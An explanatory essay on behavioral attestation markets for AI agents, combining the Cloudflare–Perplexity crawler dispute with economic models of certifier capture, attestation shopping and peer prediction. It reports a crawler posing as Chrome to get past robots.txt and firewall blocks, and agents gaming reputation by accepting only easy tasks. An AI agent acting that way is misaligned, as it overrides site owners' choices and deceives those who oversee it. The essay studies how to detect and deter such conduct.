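# Can a market of independent attestors govern AI agents reliably?

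## What a behavioral attestation is and how a market in them would work

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for someone, such as fetching web pages, buying goods or writing code. Its operator is the person or firm that runs it and is responsible for it. Outsiders who deal with the agent, such as a website it visits or a shop it buys from, usually have only the operator's word for how it behaves. A behavioral attestation is meant to give them better evidence. It is a signed, published claim that a particular agent did or did not do a particular thing, made by an attestor, which is a person, firm or program that does not run the agent. In a market for attestations, many attestors would compete, anyone could dispute their claims, and nobody would have to believe them.

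### A case from 2025

Website owners use a text file, robots.txt, to ask automated visitors to leave certain pages alone, but the file can't block them. In the summer of 2025, customers of Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, complained about Perplexity, whose AI product answers questions from web pages. They had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules against its two declared crawlers, but Perplexity was still accessing their content.

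Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* how Cloudflare tested the complaint. The company bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, added a robots.txt file that barred all bots, and asked Perplexity questions about the sites. Perplexity's answers described the pages in detail. Cloudflare also saw that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests followed from a crawler that posed as Chrome on a Mac and used internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. Cloudflare then ran the same test on ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. That bot read the file and stopped, which shows that an agent could pass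 the test.

Cloudflare published the finding in August, removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and gave every customer a rule that blocks the undeclared crawler. A Perplexity spokesperson immediately called the post a "sales pitch" and said the bot was not Perplexity's, CyberScoop reported. In a fuller reply, reported in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, the company said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, for Perplexity's, and that Perplexity sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase.

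That reply matters much more for the daily count than for the test domains, where the question is how text from unlisted pages got into Perplexity's answers. In principle, anyone can buy a domain and repeat the test, but Corral and colleagues expected the behavior to change as soon as they published their post, so a clean result in September would prove little about August. Disputes over past conduct therefore depend heavily on what evidence the attestor kept.

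### The signed record

A market in attestations works better if software can easily read each one, check who wrote it and notice if the author has withdrawn it. The label record of the AT Protocol, the open standard beneath the social network Bluesky, comes closer to this than a blog post does. The specification, atproto's *Labels*, gives the record nine fields. The values on the right are from an invented record about an invented agent.

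| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ver | Version of the format | 1 |
| src | Identifier of whoever makes the claim | did:web:attestor.example |
| uri | The account or piece of content the claim is about | did:web:agent.example |
| cid | Optional: one exact version of that content | absent |
| val | The claim, a short string of at most 128 bytes | ignores-robots-txt |
| neg | Optional: true if the record withdraws an earlier one | absent |
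| cts | Time of creation | 2026-03-02T09:00:00Z |
| exp | Optional: time of expiry | 2026-06-02T09:00:00Z |
| sig | Cryptographic signature | a string of bytes |

The identifiers that begin with "did" are decentralized identifiers, which point to a public document containing the owner's public keys. To sign, the attestor puts every field except the signature into a fixed binary form, computes a short digest with the SHA-256 hash function, and signs the digest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that the attestor signed the claim and that it has not been changed since. It does not show that the claim is true. The attestor also supplies the date, which the protocol does not verify.

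To withdraw a claim, the attestor publishes a second record with the same source, subject and value, a later time, and the "neg" field set to true. Under the specification, this cancels the earlier label without asserting its opposite. An operator who wins a dispute therefore only gets the label withdrawn, and would need a separate favorable attestation to show that anyone had cleared the agent.

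Attestors should set an expiry date more often than its status as an optional field suggests. ChatGPT-User passed Cloudflare's test in August 2025. On December 9, OpenAI removed the wording that implied the bot would comply with robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. A favorable attestation issued in August with no expiry date would have stayed in effect after OpenAI dropped the policy it covered.

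The bigger gap is the lack of evidence, because the specification advises against putting scores or web addresses in the value and no other field has room for them. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, includes a fuller sample credential. It is signed, names the benchmark and its version, gives a score of 0.785 out of 1, links to a report and includes a hash of the data, so that a reader can tell if somebody later swaps the data. An attestation about conduct needs similar fields for anybody to contest it on its merits.

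### Labels, attestations and adjudication

*Who Gets to Say Stop?*, an April 2026 essay on the AT Protocol by astral100, distinguishes labels, attestations and adjudication. A label classifies ("this content is X"), for instance by marking a post as spam or an account as automated. An attestation reports an act ("this agent did X"), and adjudication supplies the judgment ("and that matters because"). A string like "ignores-robots-txt" stretches the label format, which was designed largely for moderating content, because it describes an agent's conduct. According to the essay, only labels were working. One group had published a format for attestations about reputation, but it was empty.

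*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed login standard, uses "attestation" differently, to mean cryptographic proof of an agent's integrity, origin or compliance with a policy. Such proof can establish which software is running without showing what it has done. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as a verifiable claim that a counterparty can use without trusting the issuer. Behavioral attestations mostly don't meet this definition, because a reader can verify the signature but has to trust the observation or repeat it.

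Adjudication is a separate job because people can agree on what happened and still disagree on whether it was wrong. OpenAI states that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page. TollBit, a company that monitors bots and licenses content for publishers, counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* explains. By that count, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt, in the first half of 2026. OpenAI could accept that figure and still deny that the requests were wrong.

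Courts adjudicate too. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. The judges thought Amazon unlikely to succeed with its claim that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, on the court's reading, it is the user who accesses the site through the agent. Who accesses the site is a legal question that even an accurate log of the agent's requests could not have settled.

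Astral would rather have the affected community judge, but concedes that this can turn into peer pressure and that whoever tells the story first tends to frame it.

### Who takes part and who pays

Besides the operator and the attestor, the market needs a relying party, which uses attestations to decide how to treat an agent. A relying party is a gatekeeper if it has enough reach that its refusal shuts out an agent or an attestor. Web browsers, for example, are gatekeepers for the firms that issue security certificates to websites. In the Perplexity case, Cloudflare observed the conduct, published the claim and acted on it across its network. In a market, different parties could do these jobs.

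The AT Protocol already has the infrastructure for that. A labeler is a service that publishes labels on accounts or content, which users or apps may choose to apply, and atproto's *Creating a Labeler* explains how anyone can run one on their own server. The labeler publishes a list of the label values it uses and how each should affect what users see. An app can include in each data request a list of the labelers whose labels it is requesting. If it sends no list, the service answering the request may use a default one, which gives whoever sets the default much of a gatekeeper's power.

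Somebody has to cover the cost of observing. There are four ways to do it:

- **The operator pays.** Companies hire their financial auditors this way. The attestor gets cooperation and a steady income, and both depend on the goodwill of the party it judges.
- **The relying party pays.** Site owners buy bot monitoring from firms like Cloudflare. The attestor's income comes from people who want to know the truth, or at least want protection.
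- **A levy on the industry pays.** Every operator pays into a common fund, and somebody else assigns the attestors. A harsh verdict then need not lose the attestor a client, though whoever runs the fund gains influence.
- **Nobody pays.** Volunteers observe and publish, for as long as they have the time.

Having relying parties pay for attestations removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but attestors may still have a stake in the results. *The Agentic Web Index* from Known Agents, a firm that sells traffic tools to site owners, puts bots' compliance with robots.txt at 98.5% across more than 5,000 sites. TollBit found that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 bypassed the file, Digiday reported. For ChatGPT-User alone, Known Agents' *What is ChatGPT-User?* puts compliance at 96.2% as of October 31, 2026, while TollBit found that 42% of the bot's scrapes in late 2025 went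 to sites that had blocked it.

Different sites, dates and counting rules may explain the whole gap. Still, Known Agents sells a tool that writes robots.txt files, so it gains if site owners think the files work, while TollBit sells licensing, so it gains if they think the files fail. Even if neither firm distorted its numbers, a buyer could reasonably want a back-check, which is a second, independent measurement of a sample of the same cases.

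### Capture, collusion and gaming

An attestor is captured when money, dependence or pressure leads it to serve those it judges or another powerful party. When Cloudflare accused Perplexity of hiding its crawling activity, Perplexity described itself in its reply as Cloudflare's "own customer", according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. It would have been capture if Cloudflare had withheld the finding to keep Perplexity's account. Cloudflare published it, but it had far more revenue at stake with the sites that were complaining than with Perplexity.

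Collusion is an agreement to misreport, either between an attestor and an operator or among attestors. For example, two operators might agree to give each other's agents top marks. A single party can get the same effect with Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that pose as separate people or agents. Agent registries on blockchains look exposed to both. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 29,626 feedback entries from just 108 addresses on one chain, and *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements in which one top-score review lifts the median rated agent over a typical trust threshold. Concentrated feedback doesn't prove collusion, but it means an honest majority can't be assumed.

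Gaming is when the operator or the agent changes how the agent behaves or appears under assessment without changing how it behaves in use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that accepts only simple, low-risk tasks to build up its reputation. The attestations about such an agent could all be true and still give a misleading overall impression.

### When an attestation has consequences

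An accurate record has no effect until somebody acts on it. According to the AT Protocol's developer guide, also titled *Labels*, users can choose to hide labeled content, show a warning or ignore the label, except for a few system-wide labels. Similarly, an agent can collect bad attestations indefinitely without consequence if nobody refuses to deal with it.

By contrast, Cloudflare attaches consequences to its attestations. Its *Verified bots* requires a bot seeking Verified status to identify itself honestly and behave without abuse, which includes obeying robots.txt. Since July 2026, the status has only made a bot eligible for admission, and the site owner's choice of category determines whether it gets in. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, call the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth".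 The threat of losing access lets Cloudflare govern bots, which a label that users may ignore could not do. It also gives one company enough power that its mistakes can seriously harm others. Some of the 2026 audit laws aim to attach consequences by statute instead.

### What "reliable" would mean

Reliability depends on false passes, false alarms, coverage and speed. A false pass is a favorable attestation for an agent that misbehaves, and a false alarm is an unfavorable one for an agent that behaves well. Coverage is the share of agents, and of their conduct, that anyone has examined. Speed is how quickly a warning reaches relying parties after misconduct starts, and how quickly a withdrawal reaches them after a mistake is discovered.

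The two error rates can mislead even when both look good. If 50 of 1,000 agents misbehave, and an attestor flags 90% of those 50 and 5% of the rest, it will flag 45 misbehaving agents and about 48 others, so about half of its flags will be wrong.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Well-behaved | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

Of some 92 flagged agents, about 45 are bad. A gatekeeper that blocks every flagged agent shuts out slightly more good agents than bad ones, and 5 bad agents still get through. Good agents far outnumber bad ones, so a small error rate among the good produces about as many flags as a high detection rate among the bad. If *p* is the share of agents that misbehave, *d* the share of those the attestor catches and *f* the share of good agents it flags by mistake, the chance that a flagged agent is bad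 is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Perfect detection would raise that chance only from 49% to 51%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 83%. A pass is much more reliable than a flag here, since only about one passed agent in 180 is bad.

These figures assume that the attestor examines every agent. If it examined 400 of them at random, it would expect to find 18 of the bad ones, and the other 32 would carry no flag. An agent may then have a clean record only because nobody examined it. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) makes this point about newer bots. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, so on the rest it has no such rule to break.

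Now suppose five competing attestors have these same error rates and make their mistakes independently. If an operator can try all five and show only the best result, which is called attestation shopping, a bad agent has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass, so about 20 of the 50 bad agents could show one. A gatekeeper that required a pass from all five would stop practically every bad agent but would also reject about 215 of the 950 good ones. If all five attestors used the same test, they would make the same mistakes, and five would give almost the same results as one.

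## Theory: when a paid attestor has reason to tell the truth

The five attestors in the last example made honest mistakes. An attestor may also pass a bad agent deliberately, because the operator pays it to or because it wants to save money on testing. Economists have modeled this temptation for decades, usually for credit rating agencies, auditors or product certifiers. In a typical model, a seller knows how good its product is, a buyer doesn't, and a certifier earns money by informing the buyer. For AI agents, the operator is the seller, the relying party is the buyer and the attestor is the certifier.

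### The reputation inequality

The standard reason to expect honesty is that an attestor's income depends on people believing it. Suppose it earns a margin of *m* in each period for as long as relying parties believe it, and that a dollar next period is worth *d* dollars to it today. Its future business is then worth *dm* + *d*²*m* + *d*³*m* and so on, which adds up to *dm*/(1 − *d*). Now an operator offers it a one-time gain of *b* for a false pass. If it accepts, relying parties find out with probability *q*, and then nobody believes it again. The attestor has reason to refuse only if

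*b* ≤ *q* · *d* · *m* / (1 − *d*)

With *m* = $10,000 and *d* = 0.9, the future business is worth $90,000. If *q* = 0.1, a false pass costs the attestor $9,000 on average, so it refuses any bribe up to that amount and accepts anything above. If competition halved the margin, the limit would fall to $4,500, while doubling the chance of discovery at the original margin would raise it to $18,000.

The discount factor *d* reflects both the attestor's patience and the chance that it will still be in business next period, which may be low for a young firm in a young market. At *d* = 0.5, the limit falls from $9,000 to $1,000.

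The gain *b* can be a bribe, the money saved by skipping a test, or other work from a grateful client. It also depends on what a pass is worth to the operator. A pass that gets an agent through Cloudflare's default block is worth far more than a label that users may ignore, so giving attestations consequences also makes false ones more tempting.

Relying parties usually can't tell a lie from a mistake, so the inequality overstates the incentive to be honest. Suppose they abandon any attestor whose pass turns out to be wrong, and an honest attestor has a 2% chance of losing its business this way in each period. The attestor then has less to lose by lying, because it may lose its business even if it is honest, and lying raises that risk only from 2% to 10%. The limit drops from $9,000 to about $6,100.

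An attestor can also lose its reputation only once, however many lies it tells. Our attestor would refuse $5,000 for a single false pass. But if it could sell 15 at once, it would collect $75,000 against a 79% chance of losing $90,000, an expected loss of about $71,500, so it should accept. This matters when the attestor is a program that can issue thousands of attestations.

### Capture and the pull toward a single certifier

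Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, applies this argument to a model of a full market. A new producer arrives each period with one item, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the producer knows the quality beforehand, but buyers learn it when they use the item. Without certification, every item sells for 1/2, the average quality.

A certifier charges a fee *p* and spends *c* on each honest inspection. Producers whose quality is at least 2*p* buy a certificate, so the certifier expects a profit of (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) per period. It can instead offer to certify an item as perfect, without inspecting it, in return for a bribe. The bribe that most threatens honesty is 1 − *p*. The certifier gets only a fraction λ of its value, because disguised payments are inefficient. Buyers who discover one false certificate never trust the certifier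 again. Rearranged, Strausz's condition for honesty is

λ(1 − *p*) ≤ *d*(1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *d*)

This is the reputation inequality with certain discovery (*q* = 1). The left side is the gain from cheating, and the expected profit per period replaces *m*.

One of Strausz's two main conclusions is that honesty requires high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose for profit alone, because a higher fee reduces the bribe producers will pay. The effect can be very small. If inspection is free and bribes keep their full value, the profit-maximizing fee of 0.25 sustains honesty when *d* is at least 0.857, and raising the fee to 0.293 lowers that threshold only to 0.854.

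Strausz's other conclusion matters more for a market of many attestors. Strausz expects price competition to leave one honest certifier, charging the lowest fee that can support honesty, because at that fee only a certifier with the whole market will stay honest. If two certifiers split the work evenly at the fee of 0.293, each has half as much future business to lose, while the bribe stays the same. The threshold therefore rises from 0.854 to about 0.92.

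Several competing certifiers can still stay honest at fees above the minimum if they are patient enough. But in the model, buyers trust the cheapest certifier whose fee is high enough to keep it honest, so each certifier has reason to undercut the rest, which drives competitors out. A floor under fees could keep several in business, though operators would pay more.

The advantage of size also depends on producers arriving one at a time, so that a certifier can collect only one bribe before buyers find out. An attestor that passes a thousand agents in a day could collect many bribes before then, so having more clients would increase both what it could gain by lying and what it could lose if caught. Strausz also assumes that buyers always detect a lie and that each producer uses only one certifier, which rules out attestation shopping.

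His model does explain why operators might want outside attestors. If ten producers take turns selling and each tries to build its own reputation, each must wait ten periods for its next sale, and honesty requires *d* to be at least 0.96. For a certifier serving all ten, honesty requires a *d* of only 0.854.

Strausz also applies the argument to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that separated auditing from consulting after the Enron scandal. Enron's auditor, Andersen, had allegedly received lucrative side deals in exchange for favorable audits. Banning side deals removes a channel for bribes, but Strausz notes that it also removes future income that an honest auditor would fear losing. Which effect is larger depends on whether the client can withdraw the consulting work after a harsh audit, because income that the client can withdraw this way rewards leniency more than honesty.

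### How little an honest monopolist may reveal

An honest attestor can still tell relying parties very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier maximizes its profit by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can capture much of the value of the trade.

Suppose that goods are worth anything from $0 to $100, evenly spread, and that all of them sell for $50 because buyers can't tell them apart. A certifier now offers a certificate, for a fee of $50, to any good worth more than zero. Buyers assume that a good without a certificate is worthless, so every seller whose good is worth something has to buy one. Certified goods still sell for $50, all of which goes to the certifier, and buyers have learned almost nothing. A badge that nearly every agent holds and none can do without could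 work the same way.

The result depends on a monopolist that charges everybody the same fee, and on a market in which better information would change who gets the money without making trade more efficient. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) shows that if the certifier can charge different fees for different certificates and testing is free, full disclosure always maximizes its profit. Lizzeri also found that competition can lead to full disclosure.

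*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) presents a newer model with a more worrying conclusion for AI agents. Sellers in the model know only part of the truth about their own products, much as an operator may not know how its agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation. The certifier can offer a menu of certificates at different prices, so that each seller's public choice reveals what the seller knows. It can also run tests that produce information nobody had.

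Celik and Strausz find that a monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal everything they know but limits new testing. An informative test benefits a seller with a promising product more than a seller with a weak product. If the certifier offers informative tests to weak sellers, promising sellers will be tempted to pose as weak, and the certifier must let them keep more profit to prevent this. In the paper's main worked example, the monopolist runs no informative tests at all. A monopoly attestor with these incentives would faithfully report what operators already believed about their agents but discover too little beyond that.

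*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) also finds that a profit-maximizing certifier discloses only part of the truth. In its model, only some sellers acquire information.

One advantage of vague certificates is that they are worth less to a briber. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Opacity and Honest Certification*, follow up Strausz's model and find that less precise disclosure can reduce the threat of capture. In the extreme case, nobody bribes a certifier for a certificate that tells buyers nothing. But if sellers choose how much effort to put into quality, certificates must carry information to give them a reason to try. Operators choose how carefully to build and restrain their agents, so a vague badge would discourage good conduct as well as bribery.

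Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers that sell pass/fail labels typically keep the exact test results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label on US appliances shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use. Confidential results would create a further problem for behavioral attestations, because nobody can dispute a measurement they can't see.

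### Attestation shopping

The earlier example of shopping among five honest attestors follows a general rule. If each of *n* attestors independently passes a bad agent with probability *f*, an agent that tries them all gets at least one pass with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With ten attestors and *f* = 10%, the probability is 65%. If somebody instead assigns two of the ten at random and requires both to pass the agent, it gets through 1% of the time.

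| Arrangement | Chance that a bad agent gets through |
|---|---|
| One attestor, assigned at random | 10% |
| Operator tries two and shows the better result | 19% |
| Operator tries ten and shows the best result | 65% |
| Two assigned at random, both must pass it | 1% |

Requiring two passes also shuts out about 10% of good agents, if each attestor wrongly fails 5% of them.

Shopping also makes every pass less informative. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 agents misbehaved, and about one passed agent in 180 was bad. If every operator can try ten attestors with the same error rates, almost all the good agents will get a pass, but so will about 33 of the 50 bad ones. One passed agent in 30 will then be bad. A relying party that knows this can give a pass less weight, but otherwise it will trust bad agents far too much.

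These figures assume that all the attestors are equally strict and make unrelated mistakes. If nine of them pass 1% of bad agents and one passes 50%, an operator who knows which one is lax can simply choose it. Shared blind spots reduce the gain from shopping but also make a second check less effective. Suppose each attestor still passes 10% of bad agents, but 5% of bad agents fool every attestor and the remaining mistakes are independent. Shopping among ten attestors then succeeds 45% of the time, and a bad agent passes both of two assigned attestors about 5% of the time, five times as often as when all mistakes are independent.

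According to Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010), Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) studied rating agencies that truthfully report noisy information to investors, some of whom are naive. The noisier the information, the more an issuer gains by shopping for the highest rating. Suppose ratings are right on average but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The higher of two ratings will be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of ten about 15 points too high. If the errors were a fifth as large, the inflation would also be a fifth as large.

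Operators are therefore likely to shop around most for a favorable attestor when the conduct is hard to measure. They have some choice even on a simple matter like robots.txt compliance. Known Agents reports much better compliance by ChatGPT-User than TollBit does, so an operator in OpenAI's position would naturally cite Known Agents.

In Bolton and colleagues' own model, the rating agencies can also lie. An investment is good or bad with equal probability, and each agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. Some investors understand these incentives, while others take ratings at face value. An agency that gets a bad signal reports a good one if the fee is worth more to it than the reputation it expects to lose.

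Bolton and colleagues find that investors are better off with one truthful agency than with two. If each agency is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating from one agency and a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two. The issuer publishes only the good rating, and trusting investors overpay. The result holds only if enough investors are trusting, because nobody can gain by shopping for ratings if every investor sees through it.

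Two truthful agencies are still better than one that lies, so the argument for monopoly depends on the monopolist being honest. In a two-period version of the model, where reputation is the profit an agency would lose if caught lying, Bolton and colleagues find that monopoly and duopoly agencies start lying under the same condition, so monopoly is always better. But a two-period model is weak evidence about a lasting market, and Bolton and colleagues say an infinite-horizon version would be worth exploring.

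In 2008 the three big rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay before they saw a rating. In the same model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings, but an issuer can still keep a bad one from being published. Requiring agencies to publish every rating they are paid for would stop issuers from shopping for the best one. An agency that gets its fee whatever it reports may then stop investigating, so Bolton and colleagues also want somebody to oversee its methods. Alternatively, a regulator could require issuers to buy ratings from both agencies in the model, which would eliminate lying and shopping.

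Mandatory publication would be harder to enforce for AI agents. Bolton and colleagues worry that issuers and rating agencies would still talk informally before a formal request. An operator could even run an attestor's test privately, then ask for the official result once the agent passes. Random assignment at a time the attestor chooses would make this harder, especially if the attestor also varied the test.

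### Who should pay

Stahl and Strausz argue against having relying parties pay for attestation, the obvious remedy for capture. Their reasons are unrelated to bribery.

In their model, a seller has a good of high or low quality, and high quality costs more to make than buyers would pay for a good of average quality. An honest certifier can reveal the quality for a fee. If the seller pays, the high-quality seller buys a certificate and the low-quality seller doesn't. Buyers learn the quality either way, because a missing certificate means the good is low quality.

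If the buyer pays, a missing certificate means only that the buyer didn't check. A low-quality seller sometimes charges the high price, hoping the buyer won't check, and the buyer sometimes pays for an inspection. Buyers want inspections most when they are most uncertain, so the certifier sets a fee that keeps them uncertain. Stahl and Strausz find that total value is higher when the seller pays, at any fee between the cost of certification and what a monopolist would charge.

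This changes if the certifier receives a large enough subsidy. When inspections are cheap for buyers, occasional ones are enough to discipline low-quality sellers, which saves the cost of testing every good seller. By this argument, consumer organizations funded partly by donations or public money are right to serve buyers. An attestor that used levy money to run random checks on agents would be in a similar position.

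Stahl and Strausz set capture aside and conclude that rating agencies should switch to being paid by investors only if capture is significantly worse when issuers pay. They point out that a low-quality seller would like to bribe the certifier whoever pays the official fee. But an operator who pays the fee can also reward leniency without a bribe, by hiring the same attestor again. Bolton and colleagues find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings for large or repeat issuers.

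The advantage of seller payment also depends on relying parties being able to infer something from a missing attestation. They can do so only if they know that a good operator would have found one worth buying. In a new market, an agent may have no attestation because its operator is small or hasn't heard of the service. Relying-party payment has a practical weakness too. Once an attestation is public, everyone else can read it for free, a problem that doesn't arise in a model with one buyer.

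The reputation inequality assumes that honesty is good for business, but this can fail when sellers choose the certifier. In *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, Bouvard and Levy show that a reputation for accuracy attracts high-quality sellers but sometimes repels low-quality ones. A monopolist certifier may therefore earn most with a middling reputation, which would give it reason to make its certificates less accurate. They also find that a second certifier helps if each seller uses only one, but may make things worse if sellers hold several certificates.

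### The case for competition

These models may understate the value of competition, because most of them assume that a certifier caught lying suffers the same punishment whether or not it has rivals. *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, argues that contracts alone should often give certifiers adequate incentives to screen accurately, though it accepts that markets may fail.

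The most important factor is whether investors can switch to another agency. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that they can do this when there are two agencies, but not when a monopoly agency is caught lying. A monopoly attestor may therefore keep much of its business after a scandal. They also describe work by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2008), in which a monopoly rating agency builds a reputation for accuracy and then exploits it by selling inflated ratings.

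Rivals can also expose one another, which raises *q*, the chance of discovery. A competitor has the skill to repeat a test and, if clients would switch to it, a reason to publish the result. If a caught attestor loses a share *s* of its future margin, the limit becomes *q* · *s* · *d* · *m* / (1 − *d*). The table keeps *d* at 0.9 and uses invented values for the rest.

| Market | Margin (*m*) | Chance of discovery (*q*) | Share lost (*s*) | Largest gain refused |
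|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, everyone leaves | $10,000 | 10% | 100% | $9,000 |
| Monopoly, few can leave | $10,000 | 10% | 30% | $2,700 |
| Two attestors, everyone leaves | $5,000 | 10% | 100% | $4,500 |
| Two attestors that check each other | $5,000 | 30% | 100% | $13,500 |

Competition that halves the margin makes attestors more honest if it more than doubles *q* times *s*. That seems achievable, particularly where the monopolist's clients cannot leave. It would be harder with ten attestors, since each would have a tenth of the margin, although ten rivals might also do more checking.

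Specialization could also make attestations more accurate. One firm might test crawlers while another tests shopping agents. An abstract quoted by the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reports that new entrants to card grading used more precise signals and finer cutoffs than the incumbent. If relying parties want different kinds of accuracy, attestors can compete on quality and keep their margins. How competition has affected accuracy in other markets, such as auditing and rating, is a question for statistical studies.

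All of this depends on who chooses the attestors. If relying parties decide which attestors count, an attestor loses business when it gets caught lying. If operators decide, a strict attestor loses business, because the clients most likely to leave are those who got bad marks, and they leave for somebody more lenient. The case for competition is therefore much stronger for attestors that answer to websites and shops than for those that operators hire.

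Rivals must also have something to gain from exposing a dishonest attestor. Bolton and colleagues mention that investors might punish the whole industry when one agency gets caught, in which case its rivals would do better to keep quiet. Even a rival that speaks up may not be believed, since it profits from the accusation. Perplexity dismissed Cloudflare's findings as a sales pitch, and an attestor accused by a competitor could say the same.

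Finally, somebody has to be able to establish the truth. A rival that doubts a report about a crawler can repeat the test, but it can't do that for an agent's private advice to a customer or for a judgment call that experts would dispute. When the truth never comes out, *q* is zero, and reputation gives an attestor no reason to refuse even a small gain from lying. For such cases, economists have designed schemes that pay attestors when their reports match.

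## Theory: getting honest reports when nobody can check the answer

Suppose an AI agent gives a customer private financial advice, and two attestors read the transcript to judge whether the advice suited that customer. Nobody will ever publish the right answer, so a fund rewarding accuracy can only compare the two attestors' reports. Payment schemes based on such comparisons are called peer prediction.

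### Paying attestors to agree

Take two attestors that are each 90% accurate, meaning that each flags 90% of bad agents and passes 90% of good ones. Their mistakes are independent, and 5% of agents are bad. If both test the same agent and report honestly, their reports combine like this:

| | Second attestor passes | Second attestor flags |
|---|---|---|
| First attestor passes | 77% | 9% |
| First attestor flags | 9% | 5% |

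The reports match 82% of the time. If the fund pays for every match, the attestors can earn more by testing nothing, because two attestors that always report "pass" match every time.

Attestors can gain by hiding violations even if they don't collude. Suppose the first attestor finds a violation and knows that the second is honest. When so few agents are bad, most flags are false alarms, and the second attestor will flag the same agent only 5 times in 14 (36%). The first attestor is therefore more likely to match the second if it reports a pass. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one.

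Their solution is to pay for prediction instead of agreement. The fund uses the first attestor's report to forecast the second's, and pays the first attestor according to how accurate the forecast is. If the first reports a flag, the fund forecasts a 36% chance that the second will also flag the agent. If the first reports a pass, the forecast is 10%. One suitable score is the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the second attestor's actual report. This score is highest on average when the forecast matches what the first attestor believes. After finding a violation, the first attestor expects a score of −0.65 for an honest flag and −0.88 for a false pass, so it should report the flag. The fund can add a constant to make the payments positive.

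The fund has to do this arithmetic, though the attestors don't, and it needs to know how common bad agents are and how accurate the attestors are. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to proceed without knowing these things in advance: asking the raters for the missing information, or comparing their reports across many tasks.

A worse problem is that honesty isn't the only stable outcome. If both attestors always say "pass", each scores −0.11 every time, while honest attestors average −0.38, even before paying for any tests. Miller and colleagues point out that raters can't all gain from collusion if they fund one another's rewards. They also suggest choosing each rater's partner at random after the reports are in. But always saying "pass" is such an obvious strategy that attestors could settle on it without knowing who their partners were.

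### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, address this by scoring attestors across several tasks. Suppose both attestors test agent A, while only the first tests agent B and only the second tests agent C. Each attestor gains a point if their reports on A match and loses a point if the first's report on B matches the second's report on C. Any match between B and C is a coincidence, so the subtraction removes the agreement that would have happened anyway. The attestors must not know in advance which agents the fund will use to add a point and which to subtract one.

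In our example, each honest attestor flags 14% of agents and passes 86%. Reports on different agents therefore match 0.14² + 0.86² = 76% of the time, so honest attestors average 0.82 − 0.76, or about 0.06 points. Two attestors that always say "pass" gain a point and lose a point every time, so they score zero. An attestor that always says "pass" also averages zero when its partner is honest.

So honest reporting scores higher, but only slightly, and its advantage shrinks as misbehavior becomes rarer. The last column of the table below shows how much a point must be worth to cover a $10 test.

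| Share of agents that are bad | Match on same agent | Match on different agents | Honest attestor's average | Needed value of a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.32 | $31 |
| 5% | 82% | 76% | 0.06 | $164 |
| 1% | 82% | 81% | 0.013 | $789 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 82% | 0.0013 | $7,820 |

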